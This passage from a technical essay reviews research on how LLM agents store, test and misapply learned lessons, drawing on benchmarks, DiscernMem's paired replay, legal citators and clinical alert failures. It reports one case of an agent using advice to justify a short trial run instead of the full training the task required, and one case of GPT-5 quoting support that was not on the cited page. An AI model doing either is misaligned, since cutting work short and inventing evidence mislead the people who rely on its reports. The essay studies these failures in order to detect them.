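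Someone must therefore decide whether code or a model should check each condition. *Not Self-Decidable* warns that if code checks a condition that needs judgment, it can miss violations silently, and every agent that uses the rule will repeat the mistake. If a model checks a condition that code could settle, such as whether three days have passed, the agent wastes a model call each time. Rules with more conditions are harder to get right. With five conditions and a 95% chance of choosing correctly for each, the chance of getting all five right is 0.95^5, or about 77%.

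A language model can assess a lesson using any text it is given, but its assessments may be poor. When Tang and colleagues used a language model to choose which lessons to keep, 9.4% of the kept lessons did harm, only slightly less than the 10.6% they found without falsification probes.

Models can also misjudge when to use a lesson. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of giving a customer-service agent the same ten skills. In one, the skills were in the model's prompt at every turn, and the model decided when to use them. In the other, when the model drafted an action that would change the shop's records, code held the action back and supplied the skill for it.

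The agent succeeded in 83.6% of attempts when code chose the moment to use a skill and 65.6% when the model chose it. The agent also used fewer tokens per success when code chose, 101,000 instead of 147,000. However, it succeeded in 82.0% of attempts with no skills, so the skills added little even when code supplied them. The extra text in the prompt may also explain some of the harm when the model chose.

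The two kinds of check can work together. For example, code could intercept any command that deletes a lock file, and a model could then read the project's history for a reason to keep the file. This would ensure that the check happens and limit the model to one narrow question.

Developers can test a model's judgment separately from the quality of its lessons. *Skill-Use* (2026), a benchmark with 79 skills and 177 tasks, separately scores how well a model recognises the relevant skill, carries it out and shows restraint. *SkillAxe* (2026) checks a skill's description without using tasks, by measuring how far apart its "use this when" and "do not use this when" phrases are in an embedding space. This can catch a vague description, but not a clear one that omits an important exception.

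### What a passed test leaves open

FGSE works only where a program can check the outcome, so it can't test lessons about how to reassure an upset customer, for example. Tang and colleagues found the lowest rates of harmful lessons in maths and short coding problems, which have exact checks, and the highest in memory of long conversations.

Model-written probes may also miss the real boundary. *PREPING* (2026) notes that practice tasks written by a model may be impossible or may depend on tools or data the agent lacks, and it filters these tasks out. But filtering can't add a probe that the model didn't write, and a model that leaves security pins out of a lesson may well leave them out of the probes too. The archive may not help either, because the coding agent recorded its second project as a success.

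Adding tests helps only if they make mistakes on different lessons. Cheng and colleagues show that if two tests each wrongly accept 20% of harmful lessons, only 4% pass both when the errors are independent, but 20% pass when both tests accept the same ones. Their own gate combined several kinds of test, but one kind alone would have produced the same 324 decisions.

Sixteen falsification probes is also a small sample. A lesson that fails in 10% of the kind of situation being probed has a 19% chance of passing all 16 (0.9^16). If a lesson does pass all 16, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 17%. It would take 59 probes without a failure to bring that upper limit below 5%.

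Tang and colleagues prove that a stricter gate, which uses confidence limits and fresh probes, keeps the risk within its thresholds with high probability. Their default gate uses the raw rates, so the proof doesn't cover it.

Small tests can reject good lessons too. Yu and colleagues used 10 to 14 tasks to decide whether to accept changes to a memory. Two runs with an identical memory could differ by about 12 points on so few tasks. In one experiment, they recorded the test's results but ignored them. The test would have rejected two of the three changes, but with each change the agent scored at least 14.5 points higher on 86 other tasks than with its initial memory. FGSE reduces such noise by repeating runs and matching their random seeds where it can.

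Even the stricter gate's guarantee holds only for situations like the probes. Tang and colleagues show that the risk can rise by as much as the total variation distance between the probes and real situations, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two. If that distance is 0.3, a certified failure rate of 5% could be 35% in practice. An agent usually cannot measure the distance in advance.

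*Living-Harness Is an Interactive-Agent Evolver* (2026) restricts each lesson to its own family of tasks unless there is explicit support for using it elsewhere.

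## Detecting that a lesson was misapplied

An agent will sometimes misapply even a carefully tested lesson, so it needs a way to notice this afterwards. The result of the task is a poor guide. In an invented example, an agent misapplies a lesson in 10 of every 100 uses. The task fails in 6 of those 10 uses and in 18 of the 90 correct ones, so only a quarter of the failures involve misapplication. An agent that blamed every failure on the lesson's scope would usually be wrong. The other 4 misapplications end in success, so nobody would think to look for them.

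It is more informative to compare the result with what happens on the same task without the lesson.

### How coding agents misapply lessons

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Transfer Learning*, made this comparison for coding agents that used lessons from other kinds of programming work. They first ran an agent based on GPT-5-mini on six benchmarks, which range from short programming puzzles to bugs in large projects and machine-learning research. The model then wrote up each attempt in four formats:

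- **Trajectory:** the commands the agent ran and their output.
- **Workflow:** a short, reusable series of commands with a stated goal.
- **Summary:** a paragraph on what the agent did and why it succeeded or failed.
- **Insight:** a title, a description and general advice that names no specific files.

For each new task, the agent received the three most similar memories from the other benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of tasks it solved in at least one of three attempts.

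| Memory | All six benchmarks | Command-line tasks | Machine-learning research |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3 | 31.5 | 66.7 |
| Trajectories | 53.4 | 27.0 | 58.3 |
| Workflows | 53.8 | 34.8 | 58.3 |
| Summaries | 54.6 | 37.1 | 66.7 |
| Insights | 56.0 | 36.0 | 75.0 |

Memories from other kinds of work helped on average, and general advice helped most. But the gain from insights was only 1.9 points when the researchers counted single attempts, and trajectories made the agent worse at command-line tasks. (The machine-learning scores fit a benchmark of just 12 tasks, so each step of 8.3 points is one task.)

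To find out why memory sometimes hurt performance, Kim and colleagues examined tasks that the agent solved without memory but failed with it. They describe three main patterns.

Some memories misled the agent because they looked similar to the task but had a different structure. The agent then built its solution on assumptions that didn't hold. In one example that seems to fit this pattern, the agent had to add functions to a C++ project. It retrieved a workflow for creating a single R file and copied its method of writing files. The agent overwrote the project's existing files without checking how they were organised, and failed the task.

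Other memories gave the agent false confidence. After reading advice about verification, it ran a superficial check, took the result as proof, and missed part of the specification. In a related example, an agent had to train a program to navigate a maze. It retrieved advice to check that all the necessary files exist before starting an expensive experiment, and used this to justify a short trial run instead of the full training the task required.

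The agent also followed familiar good practices even where they conflicted with the task. For instance, an agent that has learned to reject malformed input might do so in a program that is supposed to skip bad records and continue.

In the maze example, the advice was sound and checking for files would have been sensible, but the agent did something the advice never recommended. This failure doesn't fit neatly into either misapplication or rule defect. Clearer wording might fix it, but narrowing the lesson's scope or correcting its advice would not.

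Kim and colleagues don't report how often each pattern occurred. Some of the failures may be unrelated to memory, because an agent can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. Since they looked only at failures, they could not find cases where the agent misapplied a lesson and passed anyway.

They also tried to prevent bad matches. On three of the benchmarks, the agent solved 58.4% of tasks with no memory and 63.0% with the three most similar insights. It solved 59.8% when a language model chose the three most helpful of 20 candidates, and 60.8% when the model rewrote the memories to suit the task. The researchers suggest that it is hard to predict at the start of a long task what the agent will need to know. If so, some misapplications will become apparent only after the agent has acted.

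### Paired replay in DiscernMem

*Remembering Is Not Enough* (Hao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes DiscernMem, a memory system for teams of language-model agents with different roles, such as a solver and a critic. It tries to distinguish misapplication from rule defects and repairs each differently. Each lesson belongs to one role and contains advice, conditions for using it, conditions for avoiding it, and a record of its past effects.

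After the team finishes a task and a program scores the result, DiscernMem examines each lesson the team used:

1. It runs the whole task again with only that lesson, which it gives to the role that owns it.
2. It runs the task with no lessons at all. One such run serves for every lesson used on the task.
3. It subtracts the second score from the first. Both runs have the same settings and random seed, and DiscernMem ignores differences of 0.01 or less on a scale from 0 to 1.
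4. A language model compares the lesson's conditions with what its owner could see before acting, such as the task description and messages from other agents.
5. If the lesson lowered the score although its conditions held, the model compares the two runs and looks for a specific fault in the advice, such as a missing step or a wrong order of actions. It must cite the steps that show the fault.

DiscernMem then reaches one of three verdicts.

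| Verdict | When it applies | What DiscernMem does |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | An avoid condition holds, whatever the lesson's effect, or the lesson did harm where its use conditions did not hold | Adds an avoid condition if the model can name one, and leaves the advice unchanged |
| Content | The lesson did harm within its recorded scope, and the model found a specific fault | Edits the advice and tests the edit |
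| Neither | Anything else, including harm that the model can't explain | Leaves the advice unchanged but records the effect |

The paper gives an example of a scope verdict. A critic's lesson was to keep only the credited director when a film lists several. The team had to name the composer of the film *Step Across the Border*. Without the lesson, the critic accepted the correct answer, Fred Frith. With it, the critic treated the question as one about directors and rejected him, so the score fell from 1 to 0. None of the lesson's use conditions covered composers. DiscernMem did not change the lesson's advice, which later helped with questions about directors.

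The other example, which received the content verdict, involves a simulated robot that moves balls between rooms. The lesson was to drop a ball at the target only when the robot is carrying the ball and the location is "reachable and valid". The simulator's output didn't show whether a location was valid, so the agent kept picking up and dropping the same ball, and its score fell from 0.75 to 0.50. DiscernMem deleted the clause about the location, which restored the score.

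That clause was a condition on when to act, and it did harm because the agent could not check whether it was met. So a record can fail because it has no condition or because it has one that nobody can check.

DiscernMem tests each edit on the task that exposed the fault, up to two earlier tasks where the lesson had helped, and one related task. On each task, the edited lesson must score at least as well as both the old lesson and no lesson, within the same tolerance of 0.01. If no edit passes after three rounds, DiscernMem stops using the lesson. A successful edit starts with an empty record, because evidence about the old advice doesn't show that the new advice works.

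DiscernMem can also retire a lesson without diagnosing it. For example, it stops using an established lesson if its three most recent effects are harmful. Harm from uses outside the lesson's scope doesn't count, so DiscernMem won't discard a good lesson just because the team kept misapplying it.

### When the recorded scope is wrong

DiscernMem compares a situation with the recorded conditions, which may differ from the lesson's true scope. Suppose the lock-file lesson's only use condition is that old entries clash with an upgrade, and a project meets that condition but also has a security pin. If the score includes a security scan, the replay would show that the lesson did harm, but DiscernMem would still class the use as within scope because nobody had recorded an exception for pins. It might instead diagnose a missing step in the advice and add "first check for security pins", which would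 be a good repair despite the wrong diagnosis. If the model found no fault, the lesson would stay as it was.

If the score covers only the tests, the replay makes the lesson look helpful. After a lesson has helped on at least two tasks, DiscernMem can write new conditions for using it, based on what those tasks had in common. It could therefore widen the lesson to cover pinned projects after two of them pass their tests.

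Another weakness Hao and colleagues point out is that DiscernMem never removes an avoid condition, and an avoid condition overrides any good results. If the model writes one that is too broad, the lesson will be blocked in situations where it would help, and later successes can't correct this. DiscernMem will also leave a real fault in the advice unrepaired if it misclassifies the fault as a problem of scope.

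### DiscernMem's results

Hao and colleagues tested DiscernMem with three programs for coordinating teams of agents. The table gives its scores, with the best competing score in brackets.

| Team software | TriviaQA (questions) | PopQA (questions) | KodCode (coding) | PDDL (planning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen | 74.6 (76.5) | 50.7 (52.7) | 81.6 (80.8) | 29.2 (27.9) |
| CAMEL | 67.7 (71.0) | 40.9 (47.2) | 81.4 (81.0) | 37.7 (28.5) |
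| MacNet | 71.2 (70.8) | 49.1 (46.4) | 81.5 (79.7) | 37.0 (30.4) |

DiscernMem did best on coding and planning with all three programs, but it did best on factual questions only with MacNet. Advice about how to act can't supply a fact that the model lacks. Answers to factual questions are also either right or wrong, so most replays show no difference and the system learns slowly.

DiscernMem's gain over having no memory is much smaller than the main results suggest. Hao and colleagues took their no-memory scores from the earlier paper on ConMem, in which AutoGen scored 16.4 on planning and 68.4 on coding. When they ran their own system without supplying any lessons, it scored 26.4 and 80.8. Compared with those runs, DiscernMem gained about 3 points on planning and 1 on coding, rather than 13 on each. They ran each setting only once, and the planning benchmark has 60 problems.

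Removing the display of conditions and two related features lowered the planning score with AutoGen from 29.2 to 27.4. The score was 26.3 when DiscernMem adopted edits without testing them, and 25.4 with both changes. Every version kept the step that separates scope from content, so the experiment doesn't show how much that step contributes. No one compared the verdicts with human judgments. One small model with 4 billion parameters made all the decisions, and a stronger model might well make better diagnoses.

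Replays require many extra runs. A task on which the team used four lessons needs five. Repairing one lesson can take up to 36 more to test nine candidate edits on four tasks each, plus any runs needed for comparison. A replay also requires a task that the team can repeat and a program can score, which rules out sending a real email or publishing a package.

DiscernMem measures each lesson alone, though the team may have used several together. Suppose the programmer's lesson is to leave formatting to the reviewer, and the reviewer's lesson is to fix formatting. The first looks harmful by itself but works well with the second. Two lessons that are harmless alone can also conflict. Removing one lesson at a time from the full set could reveal some of these interactions, but not all of them.

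A single pair of runs can also mislead, even with the same seed, because adding any text to a prompt may change what a model does. A third run with an irrelevant note of similar length would help show whether the lesson's content made the difference.

### Flags on precedents

Lawyers can't replay a case without its precedent, so they rely on what later courts wrote about the case. Commercial services called citators employ editors who read new decisions and record how each one treats the cases it cites. The main American citators are Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite. If a later court has treated a case negatively, a coloured flag warns anyone who looks it up.

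Some of these labels separate faults in a ruling ("overruled") from limits on its scope ("distinguished"). A lawyer can still rely on a case that courts have often distinguished, but should read those decisions to learn its limits. An agent's memory rarely has labels like these. If one agent finds an exception to a lesson, other agents with copies of the lesson won't learn of it unless someone updates their copies.

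Two studies cited in *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) found that citators missed or mislabelled a substantial share of negative treatments. Language models could help by reading every new decision, and researchers have tested how well they do this.

Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested language models on 236 instances where the US Supreme Court explicitly overruled its own decisions. They gave each model the full text of the later decision, typically about 17,600 words, and set three tasks. The model had to name every case the decision overruled, confirm that the decision overruled a particular case, and reject the reverse claim that the earlier case had overruled the later one. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

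| Model (2025) | Name the overruled cases | Confirm the overruling | Reject the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71 | 75 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73 | 42 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 6 | 63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1 | 12 | 92 |
| Qwen3 | 2 | 1 | 97 |

The two best models failed differently on the second task. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "unknown" 131 times. GPT-5 did so only 3 times but wrongly denied 55 overrulings. For someone checking whether a precedent is still good law, "unknown" is the safer mistake because it prompts them to read the case. The high scores on the last task mean little, since a model can get them by comparing dates or by answering "false" every time.

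Older decisions were harder for the models. GPT-5 named the overruled cases correctly for 82% of decisions since 1954, but only 35% of those from 1810 to 1881. The second figure is very rough because the oldest group had only 17 decisions. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the models were trained on less legal writing from that period.

Demir and Canbaz tested models on a wider range of treatments, using 239 citations labelled by a legal expert. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with five broad categories, getting 79% right, and GPT-5-mini did best with more detailed labels, getting 68% right. These scores are less impressive than they look, because a program that always answered "limited or distinguished" would have scored 65% on the broad categories, where that answer was acceptable for 156 of the citations.

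Some mistakes also matter more than others. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to identify 9 of the 30 precedents that courts had invalidated, and a lawyer who relied on it could have built an argument on an invalid precedent. Other mistakes are debatable. When a court criticises a rule and then declines to follow it, either description of what the court did is arguably correct.

### Citations that don't support the point

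A precedent can be good law and still not support the claim someone cites it for. An agent can make the same mistake when it cites a lesson to justify an action, for example by citing advice about stale lock files when the build failed for another reason.

Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested whether models notice such citations. Verma altered genuine citations from court opinions and lawyers' briefs so that some pointed to an unrelated case and others to the wrong page of the right case. The models saw the passage and the text it supposedly relied on, and had to judge whether the text supported the claim.

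The 14 model configurations, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases. They caught only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. Wrong pages are harder to catch because they usually concern the same dispute and use the same vocabulary. Embedding search confuses opposite goals for a similar reason.

In one example, a citation used a page about competition between casinos to support a statement about reading words in context. GPT-5 accepted the citation and quoted a supporting sentence that was not on the page. In about two-thirds of the wrong-page errors that GPT-5 missed, it said the page expressly supported the claim. An agent's explanation of why a lesson applies is therefore weak evidence unless someone checks it against the lesson and the facts.

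Verma then told the models to check that any quoted words appeared on the page. All of them caught more wrong pages, but they also rejected more valid citations. With GPT-5.4 set to reason at length, detection in court opinions rose from 60% to 73%, and false alarms rose from 13% to 20%. Some of the apparent misses may have been correct answers, since legal analysts who checked a sample disagreed with the intended labels 12% to 16% of the time.

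Verma also built a small test by replacing a passage's correct citation with a case that the cited decision had distinguished or criticised. GPT-5.4 with long reasoning caught 97% of the substitutions that used distinguished cases and 81% of those that used criticised ones. Each set had fewer than 40 examples, so the figures are only a rough guide, but they don't support Verma's suggestion that these substitutions may be even harder to detect than wrong pages.

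AI companies have released stronger models since these tests, and those may do considerably better. Even a model that read treatments perfectly would find only the problems that a later court had written about.

### Clinical alerts that stop working

In hospitals, by contrast, a computer alert can stop working without anyone writing about it. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, investigated four faults at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One alert reminded doctors to test the thyroid function of patients on amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid. The medical advice was still right, but the alert stopped when the drug's internal identifier changed in another system, because its rule still used the old one. Another alert, which reminded doctors to screen children for lead, stopped after someone accidentally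 edited its rule.

The same kind of fault that kept these alerts from appearing can also make an alert appear where it doesn't apply. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine faults, including both missing alerts and inappropriate ones. A common cause was that an alert's condition included routes by which little of a drug reaches the rest of the body. An alert about a drug's effects on the whole body might then appear for a patient who uses it only as eye drops.

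In the 2016 study, 27 of 29 chief medical information officers said their hospitals had experienced such faults. According to Healthcare IT News' *Clinical decision support malfunctions are widespread and persistent, AMIA says*, 62% of respondents cited changes to codes or data fields as a cause, and 62% cited upgrades to the records software. Wright and colleagues found that alerts that fail to appear are particularly hard to detect. Doctors can complain about an irrelevant alert, but they have no reason to suspect that one is missing.

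In *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018) collected 68 alert faults from 14 American sites. They interviewed and surveyed staff, looked for changes in how often alerts appeared, and studied cases where clinicians overrode them. An agent's developers could look for similar signs, such as users restoring a file the agent deleted. An override doesn't prove the alert was wrong, since clinicians also dismiss good alerts when they are busy or see too many.

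In *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues checked how often 226 alerts had appeared over five years. Experts looked at graphs, and the researchers also used statistical process control, which flags results outside the normal range of variation. They found 21 possible faults in 8,300 alert-months (an alert-month is one alert observed for one month) and investigated each.

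This method can miss partial failures and failures of rare alerts. Suppose an alert appears about 100 times a month. If the appearances are independent, the standard deviation is √100, or 10. A common rule flags any month more than three standard deviations from the average, here below 70 or above 130. The rule would catch an alert that stopped completely, but not one that fell to 80 because one of several drug codes had changed. For an alert that normally appears 4 times a month, the lower limit is 4 − 3 × 2 = −2, so even a month with no alerts would pass. Detecting the fault would require combining several months.

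*Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records* compares six more elaborate statistical methods on faults in four alert systems and reports that all six found the known faults. This is encouraging, but a test on known faults can't show how many unknown ones the methods would miss.

An agent's developers could likewise count how often each lesson comes up. For example, a lesson whose trigger is the file name package-lock.json would come up less often if projects moved to the package manager pnpm, whose lock file has a different name. A sudden rise might mean a trigger had started to match unrelated tasks. In either case, someone would still need to check whether the lesson itself or only the work had changed.

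### What each detector misses

Another signal is FGSE's count of violations (uses in which the expected effect doesn't occur), which continues after an agent adopts a lesson. The four kinds of detector compare different things, and each misses different misapplications.

| Detector | What it compares | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Paired replay | Scores with and without the lesson | Harm that the score leaves out, and tasks that nobody can repeat |
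| Violation counts | The expected effect and the actual one | Side effects that nobody included in the expected effect |
| Changed firing rates | How often the lesson comes up now and in the past | Lessons that were wrong from the start, and small changes |
| Later criticism | The lesson and the judgment of later users | Harm that nobody discovers or traces to the lesson |

Replay gives the best evidence about whether a lesson caused harm, but it takes too many resources to run after every task. Developers can use the other signals, which are easier to collect, to choose which lessons to replay. They should also examine a random sample of uses, because those signals won't reveal a lesson that has always caused the same unnoticed harm. If an agent misapplies its lessons in 5% of uses, a random sample of 50 uses has a 92% chance of including at least one misapplication (1 − 0.95^50). To recognize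 it, a reviewer must look for harm that the original score left out.

All four detectors could miss what the coding agent did in its second project. The tests passed, so the lesson would score well in a replay judged by those tests. The lesson also had its expected effect, came up as often as usual, and drew no complaints. A scan for known security holes would have caught the problem, but only if someone had run one and the hole was already in the scanner's database.

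Months later, a maintainer may find the security hole and trace it to the day the lock file changed. She can fix her own project, but she can't correct the lesson unless she knows the agent was following one. If the agent had named the lesson in its commit message, as a judge cites a precedent, she could report the exception. The agent's developers could then search for every other project where it followed the same lesson.
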